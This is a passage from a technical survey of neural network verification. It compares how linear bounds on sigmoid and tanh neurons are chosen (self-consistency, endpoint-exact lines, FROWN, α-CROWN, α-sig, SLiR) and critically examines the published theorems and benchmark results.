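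Theorem 1 states that backsubstitution returns exactly the minimum of this program if the activation has only one line above it and one below, backsubstitution and the program use the same lines, and both are self-consistent. A verifier is self-consistent if it uses the same lines every time it relaxes a given neuron, whichever later quantity it is bounding. CROWN is self-consistent because it draws each neuron's lines once and keeps them.

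The reason is easiest to see by working backwards from the output. The objective is linear in the last layer's activations, and each $h_i$ can take any value between its two lines, so the minimum puts each $h_i$ on the line that backsubstitution would choose for it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes backsubstitution in this way, as eliminating variables from a linear program one after another.

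Backsubstitution ignores the fourth constraint, but under self-consistency that constraint is redundant. The limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ come from backsubstitution with the same earlier lines. By induction from the first layer, they are the smallest and largest values that $z_i$ can take under the earlier constraints, so $z_i$ always stays between them. In that interval the lower line is never above the upper one, so $h_i$ can always equal the value of either line.

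A linear programming solver therefore gives no tighter a bound than backsubstitution when each side has one fixed line. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) presents the two as alternative ways to tighten bounds, and their results differ once the linear program contains more lines. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues measured this difference on a ReLU network with six layers of 100 neurons. Backsubstitution verified 160 images at 0.7 seconds each, while a linear program with both of ReLU's straight pieces as lower lines verified 201 at about 50 seconds each.

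### Pointwise tighter lines

Theorem 2 compares two self-consistent sets of lines for the same network. If every line in the first set is the same as, or pointwise tighter than, its counterpart in the second, the first set gives limits at least as tight for every neuron and every output.

By Theorem 1, each certified bound is the minimum of a linear program. For any relaxed values that the tighter lines allow, self-consistency keeps each $z_i$ inside the interval on which those lines are tighter, so $h_i$ also lies between the looser lines. The feasible set under the tighter lines is therefore contained in the feasible set under the looser lines, so its minimum cannot be lower.

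This argument needs self-consistency only for the tighter set. If the looser set violates the condition, backsubstitution still returns at most the minimum over the larger set, so the comparison still holds. Lyu and colleagues likewise prove the theorem under a weaker condition, in an appendix kept with their code.

The first hidden layer does not need this condition, because its pre-activations are exact linear functions of the input and never leave their intervals. If all later lines are held fixed, a pointwise tighter line in this layer raises the final linear bound or leaves it unchanged at every input in the box. Pointwise tighter lines therefore cannot worsen the certified bound of a network with one hidden layer.

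The theorem also justifies discarding dominated lines, as long as the verifier remains self-consistent. Starting from any valid choice of lines, the verifier can replace the first layer's lines with undominated ones, recompute the next layer's intervals, which can only shrink, and repeat this layer by layer. The resulting choice is at least as good as the original, so at least one of the best self-consistent choices contains only undominated lines.

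### How a tighter line can loosen the bound

Lyu and colleagues observed that pointwise tighter lines can give a looser certified bound. Self-consistency rules this out. One line is "pointwise tighter" than another if it is tighter between $l$ and $u$, but two lines that meet at $l$ or just below it have the opposite order further below. The true pre-activation always stays between $l$ and $u$, but a relaxed value can fall outside if the verifier computed the interval with better lines for earlier layers than it is using now.

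The small tanh network, again extended by a third tanh neuron, gives an example we can check by hand. The new neuron's pre-activation is $p = 2\tanh(x) - \tanh(2x) + 0.3$, and we want a lower bound on its output $q = \tanh(p)$. The true minimum of $q$ is $\tanh(0.3) = 0.291$.

With the tangent at 0.5 as the upper line for $\tanh(2x)$, the verifier's interval for $p$ is $[0.181, 1.047]$. On this interval, the constant $\tanh(0.181) = 0.179$ and the chord, which has slope 0.695, are both valid lower lines for $q$. They meet at the left end and the chord is higher everywhere else, so it is pointwise tighter.

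Now suppose that the verifier switches to the midpoint tangent for $\tanh(2x)$ in the final pass. The relaxed value of $p$ can then fall to −0.042, which is 0.223 below the left end of the interval. The chord keeps falling over that distance and the constant does not. The table compares this case with the two self-consistent ones:

| Tangent point for $\tanh(2x)$ when bounding $p$ | Tangent point in the final pass | Bound on $q$ with the constant | Bound on $q$ with the chord |
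|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.179 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.042 | −0.042 |

In the middle row the tighter line gives much the worse bound. In the other two rows the lowest relaxed value of $p$ is exactly $l$, where the constant and the chord meet, so they tie. (In the last row, the verifier draws both lines afresh for the wider interval $[-0.042, 1.047]$.)

The middle row also illustrates Lyu and colleagues' observation that, without self-consistency, backsubstitution and the linear program can give different bounds even when they use the same lines. The program still contains the constraint $p \geq 0.181$, and its minimum is 0.179 with either line, whereas backsubstitution with the chord returns 0.025.

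Verifiers often mix lines in ways that are less visible than using the midpoint tangent for this final pass, which nobody would do on purpose. A verifier that searches for the best lines separately for each neuron usually finds different lines for different neurons. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues take the better of two limits at each neuron, one from their main method and one from interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic amounts to using constant lines, so this also breaks self-consistency.

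Such mixing remains sound and is often worthwhile. Even the bound of 0.025 is better than the −0.042 from using the midpoint tangent throughout. But mixing removes the guarantee that a dominated line is never useful.

### Better offsets always help

Theorem 3 holds without any of these conditions. If the slopes of all lines stay fixed, raising a lower line's offset or lowering an upper line's offset never worsens the certified bound.

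The gain can be computed exactly. The collected coefficients $\Lambda_i$ do not depend on any offset, so fixed slopes mean fixed coefficients, fixed signs and the same worst input. If the offset of the line used for neuron $i$ improves by $\delta_i \geq 0$, then

$$\text{new certified bound} \;=\; \text{old certified bound} + \sum_i |\Lambda_i|\,\delta_i.$$

Parallel lines never cross, so the tighter of two stays tighter even if a relaxed value leaves its interval. Always taking the best offset $b(m)$ for a slope $m$ is therefore safe in any verifier, self-consistent or not.

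Lyu and colleagues rely on this theorem for their search method, which deliberately drops self-consistency. They restrict the search to undominated lines, but only to simplify the implementation, and they expect tighter bounds if dominated lines are included. The table above supports this expectation, since the constant is a dominated line and gives the better bound in the middle row.

### Lines that cross

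Theorem 2 does not cover two lines that cross inside the interval, and tightness criteria mostly differ on such lines. For the sigmoid on $[-2,2]$, the minimal-area upper line and the tangent at 2 cross at $z \approx 1.45$. Each has already given the better bound for some choice of later weights, so no theorem that ignores those weights could rank them. If even one pair of corresponding lines crosses anywhere in the network, the theorem cannot compare the two sets of lines.

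Zhang and colleagues give an arctan network as a counterexample to the idea that lines closer to the curve give better results. They keep the upper lines fixed and try two pairs of lower lines. The pair they describe as closer to the curve gives the output range $[-2.614, -1.572]$, and the other pair gives the narrower range $[-2.496, -1.572]$. The network has only one hidden layer, where pointwise tighter lines cannot loosen a bound, so at least one of the "closer" lines must cross the corresponding line in the other pair. The example is therefore evidence against choosing lines by area or visual closeness, but not against choosing them by the pointwise order.

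Crossings can also arise when a verifier applies a fixed rule to a changed interval. Suppose a better line in an early layer raises the lower limit of a later tanh neuron from 0 to 0.5, while the upper limit stays at 2. The minimal-area rule then moves the upper tangent from $z = 1$ to $z = 1.25$. At $z = 0.5$, the upper line rises from 0.552 to 0.638, although the interval is shorter. If the worst input puts the neuron at that point, the improvement in the early layer can lower the certified bound. Keeping the old line would have avoided this, since it is still valid on the shorter interval.

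With the endpoint-exact rule, by contrast, shrinking an interval from $[l,u]$ to $[l',u']$ never raises the upper line anywhere on $[l',u']$. If the new line is the chord, it meets the curve at both endpoints, where the old line is at least as high, so the old line is at least as high between them too. If the new line is the tangent at $u'$, the old line is at least as high at $u'$ and no steeper, so it is also at least as high everywhere to the left. Likewise, lower lines never drop. By the argument for Theorem 2, a self-consistent verifier with this rule never gets a worse bound from a smaller input box, so if it certifies some $\varepsilon$, it also certifies every smaller one.

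### Networks with non-negative weights

Zhang and colleagues proved a stronger result for endpoint-exact lines, which their paper also numbers Theorem 2. These lines are network-wise tightest if the network satisfies two conditions:

- in the first layer, the weights leaving any one input are all positive or all negative;
- in every later layer, all weights are non-negative.

Unlike the theorems of Lyu and colleagues, this one compares the chosen lines with every other valid choice, including lines that cross them. This is possible because such a network is monotone, meaning that each input either raises all neurons or lowers all of them.

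To prove this, we first replace $x_j$ by $-x_j$ for every input whose weights are negative. The input region is still a box, and all weights are now non-negative. Let $x_{\text{low}}$ be the corner where every input takes its smallest value. We then work through the layers from first to last.

1. Every pre-activation increases with every input, because weighted sums with non-negative weights and increasing activations preserve this property. So each pre-activation has its true minimum at $x_{\text{low}}$.
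2. In the first hidden layer the verifier knows the intervals exactly. At $x_{\text{low}}$ each neuron is at its lower limit $l_i$, where the endpoint-exact lower line equals the activation.
3. Suppose that the intervals are exact up to some layer. To bound a pre-activation in the next layer from below, backsubstitution meets only non-negative coefficients, because the weights and the slopes of the lines are non-negative. It uses lower lines only, and the resulting linear function has its minimum at $x_{\text{low}}$. Every line is exact there, so the computed limit equals the true minimum.

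The upper limits follow in the same way from the upper lines and the opposite corner. At the output, the certified bounds equal the true minimum and maximum, so no sound method can improve on them. The paper's less direct proof assumes that a better approximation exists and works back through the layers to a contradiction at the input.

The sign conditions are stricter than the argument requires. It is enough that all routes from the same input to the bounded quantity have the same sign, where a route's sign is the product of the signs of its weights. Neurons with a negative collected coefficient are then at their upper limit at the worst corner, where the endpoint-exact upper line has no error.

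The paper's example changes the three negative weights of the two-neuron sigmoid network to 1, 5 and 1. Both hidden neurons then compute $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$, and the bounded quantity becomes $12\,\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$. The endpoint tangents give the range $[1.430, 10.570]$, which is exactly $[12\,\sigma(-2), 12\,\sigma(2)]$. A numerical search over tangent points returned the same lines. The minimal-area lines would give $[0.775, 11.225]$.

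### Interval propagation is exact here too

Passing the interval $[\sigma(-2), \sigma(2)]$ forward also gives the range $[12\,\sigma(-2), 12\,\sigma(2)]$, without sloping lines. This works for every network the theorem covers. If $W$ has no negative entries, the lower limit after the linear part of a layer is $Wl + b$, the value the layer computes when all its inputs are at their lower limits. They all reach those limits at $x_{\text{low}}$, so interval propagation no longer combines extremes from different network inputs.

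The constant lines of interval propagation also meet the definition of network-wise tightest for these networks. The proof only requires lower lines that are exact at $l$ and have non-negative slopes, and constant lines satisfy both conditions. The theorem therefore gives endpoint-exact lines an advantage over minimal-area lines, but not over constant lines, which are the simplest bounds available.

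Zhang and colleagues mention malware and spam detection as uses of non-negative networks. If such a detector compares a single score with a threshold, the lowest score in the box is the score at $x_{\text{low}}$. Running the network once on that input determines exactly whether any score in the box falls below the threshold, so even interval propagation is unnecessary.

### The difference of two outputs

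A classifier with several outputs is harder to verify. Even if all its weights are non-negative, the last-layer coefficients of the difference $y_c - y_t$ usually have mixed signs, which violates the conditions of the theorem. The conditions hold at that layer only if one output's weights are at least as large as the other's at every neuron, which is unlikely for many pairs of classes.

The network with $y_1 = 2\tanh(x) + 0.3$ and $y_2 = \tanh(2x)$ satisfies both conditions. The theorem therefore applies to $y_1$ and $y_2$ separately, and endpoint-exact lines give their exact ranges, $[0.3, 1.823]$ and $[0, 0.964]$. But in $f = y_1 - y_2$ the input raises one term and lowers the other. The table shows how this changes the ranking of the upper lines for the second neuron:

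| Upper line for the second neuron | Lower limit of $y_1$ minus upper limit of $y_2$ | Direct bound on $y_1 - y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent at 2 (endpoint-exact) | −0.664 | −0.523 |
| Tangent at 1 (least area) | −0.882 | −0.042 |
| Tangent at 0.5 | −1.342 | 0.181 |

The two columns rank the three lines in opposite orders. The endpoint-exact line gives the best separate limits, as the theorem guarantees, but those limits are no better than interval propagation's −0.664 and don't prove the property. The line with the worst separate limits is the only one that proves it.

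Before the last step, the theorem still gives every hidden neuron its exact interval, but it doesn't determine which lines to draw on those intervals when bounding the difference. Chevalier and colleagues describe the lines of Zhang and colleagues as static, meaning that they have no parameters to tune. Tuning could not improve the bounds on the separate outputs of a non-negative network, but it can improve the bound on the difference, as the table shows.

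### Tests on non-negative networks

Zhang and colleagues tested their rule on networks they had trained with non-negative weights on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). They compared it with VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier, a 2019 method that builds its lines from a Taylor expansion at the midpoint. They reimplemented all the rules in Python and measured certified radii on the correctly classified images among the first 100 test images of each dataset. The weight constraint may well have reduced accuracy on CIFAR10, the hardest dataset, where the networks classified only about 40 percent of test images correctly.

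NeWise had the largest average certified radius on all 22 sigmoid networks in the main comparison. Its largest gain was 96.22 percent, over RobustVerifier on a fully connected Fashion MNIST network, where the average radius rose from 0.0159 to 0.0312. On the same network, the gains over DeepCert and VeriNet were 65 and 61 percent. The appendix extends the comparison to 27 sigmoid, 30 tanh and 32 arctan networks, and NeWise had the largest average radius on every one. Its largest average gain in the appendix was 207.77 percent, over RobustVerifier on a tanh network for MNIST.

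The advantage tends to grow with depth. On CIFAR10 sigmoid networks with 100 neurons per layer, the gain over DeepCert was 15 percent with four layers, 20 with five, 27 with six and 49 with nine. This is consistent with the proof, in which endpoint-exact lines keep the intervals exact at every depth, while the excess from other lines accumulates. The smallest gains, between 0.6 and 3.5 percent, were on three-layer convolutional networks for CIFAR10.

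The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 251.28 percent in certified lower bounds. This figure is the increase in the standard deviation of the radius across images for a tanh network on MNIST. The network's average radius grew by 170.99 percent over DeepCert's. Zhang and colleagues treat a larger standard deviation as a sign that a method is more sensitive to the individual image. But scaling every radius by the same factor also scales the standard deviation by that factor, so the gain in the average accounts for much of the increase.

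Zhang and colleagues regard these results as strong validation of their theorem. How much the results add depends on whether the verifier compared two classes by separate limits or by a bound on the difference, since the paper uses both. If it used separate limits, the theorem already guarantees that no competitor can do better, and interval propagation would have tied with NeWise on every network. If it bounded the difference, the theorem doesn't cover the comparison, and NeWise's consistent lead is evidence for something the proof doesn't establish. Interval propagation was not among the competitors, so we can't tell from the tests how much the sloping lines contributed.

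## Choosing the lines by optimising the final bound

When a network's weights have mixed signs, no rule based on a single neuron can determine which of two crossing lines will give the better certified bound. A verifier can instead treat the slope of every line as a variable and search for the slopes that maximise the certified bound. It does not need to search over the offsets, because each slope $m$ has a best offset $b(m)$.

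### One hidden layer

Write the network as $f(x) = \sum_i c_i\,\sigma(z_i(x)) + d$, and let $m_i$ be the slope of the line that backsubstitution uses for neuron $i$. The certified bound is then a function of the slopes,

$$B(m) = \min_{x \,\in\, \text{box}} \Big[\, d + \sum_i c_i\,\big(m_i z_i(x) + b_i(m_i)\big) \Big],$$

where $b_i$ is the best offset of a lower line if $c_i$ is positive and of an upper line if $c_i$ is negative.

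This function is concave, so every local maximum is also a global one. For a fixed input $x$, the term $c_i m_i z_i(x)$ is linear in the slope. The offset of an upper line is the maximum of $\sigma(z) - mz$ over the pre-activation interval. For each $z$ this expression is a straight line in $m$, and a maximum of straight lines is convex, so multiplying it by a negative $c_i$ makes it concave. The offset of a lower line is the minimum of the same straight lines, which is concave and stays concave when multiplied by a positive $c_i$. The expression in brackets is therefore concave in the slopes at every $x$, and a minimum of concave functions is concave.

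The argument needs fixed pre-activation intervals, which a single hidden layer always has. It does not use the S shape, so it holds for any activation function.

The gradient has a simple form too. Let $t_i$ be the point where the line for neuron $i$ touches the curve, and $x^*$ the worst input. A small change of slope tilts the line about its point of contact, so the offset changes by $-t_i$ per unit of slope, and

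$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial m_i} = c_i\,\big(z_i(x^*) - t_i\big).$$

A gradient ascent step on the final bound moves the tangent point towards the neuron's pre-activation at the worst-case input, where the gap between the line and the curve affects that bound.

The network with $f(x) = 2\tanh(x) - \tanh(2x) + 0.3$ has only one slope worth searching, that of the upper line for its second hidden neuron, because the lower line for the first is always the chord. Suppose the search starts from the midpoint tangent and changes the slope by 0.2 times the gradient at each step:

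| Step | Slope | Tangent point | Worst input | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.420 | 1.000 | $x = 0$ | −0.042 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.719 | $x = 0$ | 0.129 |
| 2 | 0.764 | 0.531 | $x = 1$ | 0.215 |
| 3 | 0.470 | 0.925 | $x = 0$ | 0.006 |

One step is enough to prove the property. After two steps the bound is close to its maximum of 0.218, which it reaches at a slope of 0.762. At that slope the contributions of the two neurons cancel, so the linear lower bound on $f$ is constant.

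The third step loses nearly all of the gain. At slope 0.762, the worst input switches from one end of the box to the other, so the gradient jumps from 0.53 to −1.47. A step of fixed size overshoots this kink. A practical search therefore has to shrink its steps or keep the best lines found so far.

### Deeper networks

With two hidden layers, the slope of a line in the second layer multiplies everything that reaches it from the first, including the first layer's slopes. With $k$ hidden layers, the coefficient of an input is a sum of products of $k$ slopes. Products of slopes are not concave. For example, the product $ms$ of two slopes is 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$, but 0.25 halfway between, below the average of 0.5.

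The certified bound can inherit this defect. Let the small network feed one more neuron, $q = \tanh(f - 2)$, whose pre-activation interval by interval propagation is $[-2.664, -0.177]$. The curve is convex there, so any tangent on that interval can serve as the lower line for $q$. The search now has two slopes, one for the upper line of $\tanh(2x)$ and one for the lower line of $q$:

| Slope for $\tanh(2x)$ | Slope for $q$ | Lower bound on $q$ |
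|---|---|---|
| 0.071 | 0.025 | −0.9872 |
| 0.416 | 0.066 | −0.9671 |
| 0.762 | 0.107 | −0.9449 |

Both slopes in the middle row are halfway between those in the other two rows. The middle row's bound is slightly below the average of the other two bounds, −0.9660, so the bound is not a concave function of the slopes.

In a network with two hidden layers and fixed intervals, the bound is still concave in either layer's slopes as long as the other layer's lines don't change. A search that alternates between the layers never makes the bound worse, but it can end at a point where changing either layer alone can't improve the bound, although changing both together would.

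In practice the intervals are not fixed either, because the slopes in early layers determine the intervals of later layers and therefore the offsets that later lines need. Zhang and colleagues credit Lyu and colleagues with a proof that even finding the tightest lines for each neuron's own limits, one neuron at a time, is a non-convex problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that solving the problem exactly for a whole network is impractical when the network has two or more hidden layers.

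Every slope comes with an offset that makes its line valid, so every point the search visits yields a correct bound. If the verifier stops at a poor local maximum, the bound is looser but still sound. The verifier can stop as soon as the bound turns positive.

It is less clear how often poor local maxima occur. Chevalier and colleagues report that their searches converge smoothly to what appears to be a global maximum, and they cite 2020 work that found spurious local optima to be very rare in problems with a similar staged structure. But smooth convergence is weak evidence of a global maximum, because a search can converge just as smoothly to a poor local one.

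### FROWN and its separate lines for each quantity

Lyu and colleagues published the search method FROWN ("Fastened CROWN") in 2019, together with their theorems on when tighter lines help. For S-shaped activations, FROWN adjusts the tangent points by gradient steps within the ranges that keep the lines valid and undominated. It runs a separate search for each quantity it bounds, so a neuron may have one pair of lines when the verifier bounds a later neuron and another pair when it bounds the output.

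Lyu and colleagues tested FROWN on various networks and report that it certifies larger robust regions than CROWN. They also compared how efficiently FROWN and linear programs improve CROWN's bounds. A linear program can combine several lines per neuron, but the verifier must choose those lines beforehand, whereas FROWN can use any slope in the range.

Searching separately for each limit takes a lot of computation. A network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons would need 5,000 searches before the verifier reaches the output, because each of the 2,500 neurons beyond the first layer has a lower and an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues consider the method hard to scale for this reason. They also cite experiments by Wu and Zhang in which it did not always certify a larger radius than fixed rules did. This can happen because the search for an early neuron optimises that neuron's own limits,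 and better limits do not guarantee a better final bound when the lines for later neurons cross.

### A search for one hidden layer

With a single hidden layer there are no intermediate limits to search for, and the problem is concave. Zhang and colleagues treated this case separately in 2022, with a procedure they call Algorithm 1:

1. Compute each hidden neuron's pre-activation interval from the input box.
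2. If the chord is a valid upper or lower line, fix it. Otherwise, find the limiting tangent on each side.
3. For every line that is still free, choose a random tangent point within its valid range.
4. For a preset number of rounds, compute the certified bound, move the tangent points along its gradient, and accept the new lines if the bound has improved.

The procedure varies tangent points rather than slopes. The bound need not be concave in the tangent points, but the slope changes monotonically with the tangent point, so the bound has the same local maxima whether it is written in terms of tangent points or slopes. A search over either can therefore end only at the best bound, if it runs long enough.

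The lower and upper bounds on an output each need a separate search. For the two-neuron sigmoid network with $f = 7h_2 - h_1$, Algorithm 1 returned the range $[0.307, 5.693]$. The two ends add up to 6, as they should, because reversing the signs of both inputs turns $f$ into $6 - f$.

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on 40 networks with one hidden layer, mixed weights, and sigmoid or tanh activation. They compared its certified radii with those from the rules of DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier. These are average radii for five of the architectures:

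| Network | Sigmoid, search | Sigmoid, DeepCert | tanh, search | tanh, DeepCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, one 5×5 filter | 0.0706 | 0.0437 | 0.0489 | 0.0286 |
| MNIST, convolutional, five 3×3 filters | 0.0682 | 0.0477 | 0.0289 | 0.0192 |
| Fashion MNIST, convolutional, one 5×5 filter | 0.1013 | 0.0877 | 0.0658 | 0.0555 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 50 neurons | 0.0357 | 0.0275 | 0.0241 | 0.0197 |
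| MNIST, fully connected, 250 neurons | 0.0364 | 0.0256 | 0.0240 | 0.0166 |

On the convolutional networks, the search improved on DeepCert's average radius by 15 to 71 percent. On the fully connected MNIST networks, it beat the best of the three fixed rules by 20 to 45 percent. These are large gains for networks this shallow, where every rule uses the same exact intervals and only the lines differ. The comparison leaves out the endpoint-exact rule, so we can't tell from it how far that rule falls short of the best lines when weights are mixed.

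The search took about 0.3 to 3 seconds per image, roughly 5 to 30 times as long as the fixed rules, which took at most 0.11 seconds.

The largest improvement that Zhang and colleagues report for these tests in their main text, 160.66 percent, again refers to the standard deviation of the radius, not its average. For the MNIST network with one 5×5 filter and sigmoid activation, the standard deviation for the search is 0.0358 in the main text but 0.0306 in the appendix, while the figures for the three fixed rules agree. Two runs that both reached the maximum of a concave problem would have certified the same radii. The search starts from random points and runs for a preset number of rounds, so at least one run may have stopped before reaching the maximum. If so, the radii above understate what the best lines can certify.

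### α-CROWN makes the search routine

Xu and colleagues introduced α-CROWN in 2021, and it made slope optimisation a standard part of verification. For example, when a ReLU's input interval contains zero, CROWN fixes the slope $\alpha$ of the lower line at 0 or 1. α-CROWN keeps $\alpha$ as a variable for each neuron, updates it using the gradient of the certified bound, and clips it to the range from 0 to 1.

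This suits the software and hardware used to train networks. Backsubstitution consists of matrix products and sign choices, so an automatic differentiation library can return the gradient for all slopes at once. According to Kern and colleagues, α-CROWN is the leading bound propagation method with adjustable lines and is the basis of α-β-CROWN, which won the international neural network verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

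Lines for S-shaped functions are harder to optimise, because the range of useful slopes differs from neuron to neuron and the offset changes with the slope. Chevalier and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no explicitly optimisable and maximally tight family of lines existed for sigmoid-like functions. However, α-CROWN did adjust its lines for these functions, since its bounds on sigmoid networks improved during optimisation in Chevalier and colleagues' experiments. Kern and colleagues also measured clear gains on sigmoid and tanh networks.

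α-CROWN has hand-written lines for a number of activation functions and breaks others down into elementary operations, each with lines of its own. The pieces add up to a looser bound and make the network effectively deeper. For LogLog, an S-shaped function without hand-written lines, the computation failed with undefined numbers in the tests by Kern and colleagues. The two methods below replace the hand-written lines with a formula for the offset.

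### An offset formula for the sigmoid

The method of Chevalier and colleagues, α-sig, uses the slope as its only variable. This requires the offset of a tangent as a function of its slope, without the tangent point. The sigmoid's derivative gives

$$m = \sigma'(z) = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2}.$$

Multiplying by the denominator and then by $e^{z}$ turns this into $m\,(e^{z} + 2 + e^{-z}) = 1$, which is the same as $2m\,(\cosh z + 1) = 1$. Hence

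$$z = \pm\, t, \qquad t = \cosh^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{1}{2m} - 1\Big).$$

The sigmoid has each slope $m$ between 0 and 1/4 at two points, $z = t$ and $z = -t$. The upper tangent touches the curve at $+t$, on the concave side, and the lower tangent at $-t$, on the convex side. Substituting these points into a tangent's offset, $\sigma(z) - mz$, gives α-sig's offset formula in terms of $m$ alone.

Before the search, α-sig computes the range of useful slopes for each neuron. The steepest is the slope of the limiting tangent, which α-sig finds by iteration. It replaces the sigmoid near the current guess with a parabola of the same height, slope and curvature, solves a quadratic equation for the tangent point, and repeats. For the upper line on $[-2,2]$, one round moves a guess of 1 to 0.918, very close to the correct 0.917. But it moves a guess of 2 to 0.730, where the tangent cuts through the curve,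 so the verifier has to let the iteration converge and then round to the safe side. VeriNet's iteration never passes the limiting tangent, so it needs neither precaution.

Some neurons have only the chord as an undominated line. With function values in place of the misprinted inputs, the paper's tests for this case, its conditions (10) and (11), are

$$\sigma(u) - \sigma'(u)(u-l) \leq \sigma(l) \quad\text{(upper line)}, \qquad \sigma(l) + \sigma'(l)(u-l) \geq \sigma(u) \quad\text{(lower line)}.$$

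The chord also needs its own offset, $\sigma(l) - kl$ for slope $k$. The published algorithm applies the tangent formula to every neuron, including those bounded by a chord, where it gives a parallel line that is valid but higher. For the sigmoid on $[-2,-1]$, the chord has offset 0.419 and the formula gives 0.593. The difference of 0.174 is larger than the neuron's output range on that interval, 0.150.

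Each round of the search begins with a backward pass that finds the signs of the collected coefficients, because changing the slopes can change these signs. The algorithm then computes the certified bound, takes a gradient step and clips the slopes to their ranges. One slope per neuron is enough, because a single pass uses only one of the neuron's two lines.

Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN on 60 random networks, each with four sigmoid layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons. Each method had 300 search steps to find a lower bound on the sum of the outputs for inputs between −1 and 1. In half of the networks the random weights had the same spread throughout, and in the other half the spread shrank from one network to the next.

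| Neurons per layer | α-sig tighter, shrinking spread | α-sig tighter, constant spread | α-CROWN time | α-sig time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 37.4 s | 0.10 s |
| 10 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 37.8 s | 0.11 s |
| 50 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 38.3 s | 0.17 s |
| 100 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 37.9 s | 0.40 s |
| 500 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 53.4 s | 2.65 s |
| 1,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 82.9 s | 9.98 s |

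α-sig gave the tighter bound on 18 of the 30 networks with shrinking spread and on 24 of the other 30. On all 20 networks with at least 500 neurons per layer it was ahead, but only by 0.03 to 1.06 percent. The results on the smallest networks varied much more, from 33 percent looser to 28 percent tighter.

Chevalier and colleagues attribute α-sig's losses to its pre-activation intervals. They deliberately gave it weak intervals from interval propagation, which α-sig never improves, while α-CROWN computes tighter ones. When the weights were small, α-CROWN's better intervals helped more than α-sig's better lines. α-sig did notably well despite its weaker intervals, and the obvious next experiment is to give both methods the same intervals.

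α-sig was between 8 and 360 times faster. The highest ratios say little about the search itself, because α-CROWN took 37 to 38 seconds on every size up to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests a large fixed overhead. The two programs also do different work, since α-sig saves the time that better intervals would take. At 1,000 neurons, where the overhead matters least, the ratio is 8. And the random networks classified nothing, so the test measures the tightness of bounds but not how many useful properties either method can prove.

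### Shifting and a smooth change of variable

α-sig's formula is specific to the sigmoid. SLiR, which Kern and colleagues published in June 2026, obtains the offset by shifting, so it can use any slope for any activation function. For sigmoid and tanh it finds the highest point of $\sigma(z) - mz$ exactly. For tanh the interior candidates are $z = \pm\tanh^{-1}\sqrt{1-m}$. The main text of the paper prints an arctangent here, though its appendix has the correct function. The slip would matter in an implementation: on $[0,2]$ with slope 0.420 it would give an offset of 0.299 instead of 0.342, and the line would cut through the curve.

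If no such formula exists, SLiR encloses the function once between two piecewise linear functions and shifts its lines against those, so it doesn't need a new soundness check at every step of the search. For the functions that both support, SLiR has 154 lines of activation-specific code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

A search over the slopes themselves turned out to be unstable. In a test with the activation $\arctan(z)^2 - z$, the total bound got much worse after the first gradient step at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1. Confining the slopes to the undominated range $[a_{\min}, a_{\max}]$ helped, but the search remained sensitive to the learning rate. Kern and colleagues therefore introduced a new variable $\theta$, which can be any real number, and set

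$$m = a_{\min} + (a_{\max} - a_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

The slope then always stays inside its range, and a neuron with a narrow range automatically takes small steps. To start from a given slope, SLiR needs the inverse,

$$\theta = \log\frac{m - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - m}.$$

The printed version has $a_{\max} - a_{\min}$ in the denominator, which must be a misprint, because it would start every neuron in the lower half of its range.

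On the LogLog network for MNIST, most of the gain from the search came from the change of variable. The initial area-minimising lines proved 23 of 100 images robust, and 20 search steps raised this to 32. When Kern and colleagues searched over the slopes directly, they reached only 24. The direct search lost at most three images on each of the other five activation functions, which are not S-shaped, and lost none on two of them.

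With the change of variable, the slope approaches $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ but never reaches them, and near them it hardly responds to $\theta$. This is a drawback because the best slopes are often at an end of the range, as both are in the two-neuron sigmoid network. The area-minimising slope on a symmetric interval is also at an end, so a slope initialised there may barely move in 20 steps. Clipping, as in α-sig, lets a slope reach either end of its range and leave it again.

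Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN on two MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, one with sigmoid and one with tanh activation. They used 100 images and perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. The table gives the number of images each method proved robust, with the total running time:

| Method | Sigmoid, start | Sigmoid, optimised | tanh, start | tanh, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
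| α-CROWN | 27 (16 s) | 33 (3,185 s) | 10 (19 s) | 20 (3,579 s) |
| SLiR, exact shifting | 29 (205 s) | 33 (4,966 s) | 16 (201 s) | 21 (4,953 s) |
| SLiR, piecewise linear | 29 (257 s) | 31 (5,942 s) | 16 (541 s) | 21 (11,364 s) |

Optimisation helped in every case, most of all for α-CROWN on tanh, where it doubled the number of proofs. SLiR starts from better lines because it minimises the area numerically. Kern and colleagues show a tanh interval on which α-CROWN's initial pair encloses an area of 7.48 and SLiR's encloses 4.54. Optimisation removes nearly all of this advantage. The methods tie on sigmoid and differ by one image on tanh, which is too little to rank them. SLiR takes about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long, even with exact shifting.

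SLiR's starting lines can reasonably stand in for those of a good area-based rule, so its improvement over them shows how much optimising the final bound adds. It certified 4 more images on sigmoid networks and 5 more on tanh networks, using about 25 times the computation. On LogLog networks, where the starting lines were also area-based, it certified 9 more. The gain for LogLog on CIFAR10, where the perturbation was only 1/255, was 2. Kern and colleagues suggest that the neurons in the CIFAR10 networks had shorter intervals and therefore fewer slopes to choose from.

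The abstract's figure of up to 7.8 times more verified properties comes from a different comparison, which uses the LiSHT activation, a function that is not S-shaped. SLiR verified 86 images there, compared with 11 for a competing method that fits lines from examples.

### What "provably tightest" covers

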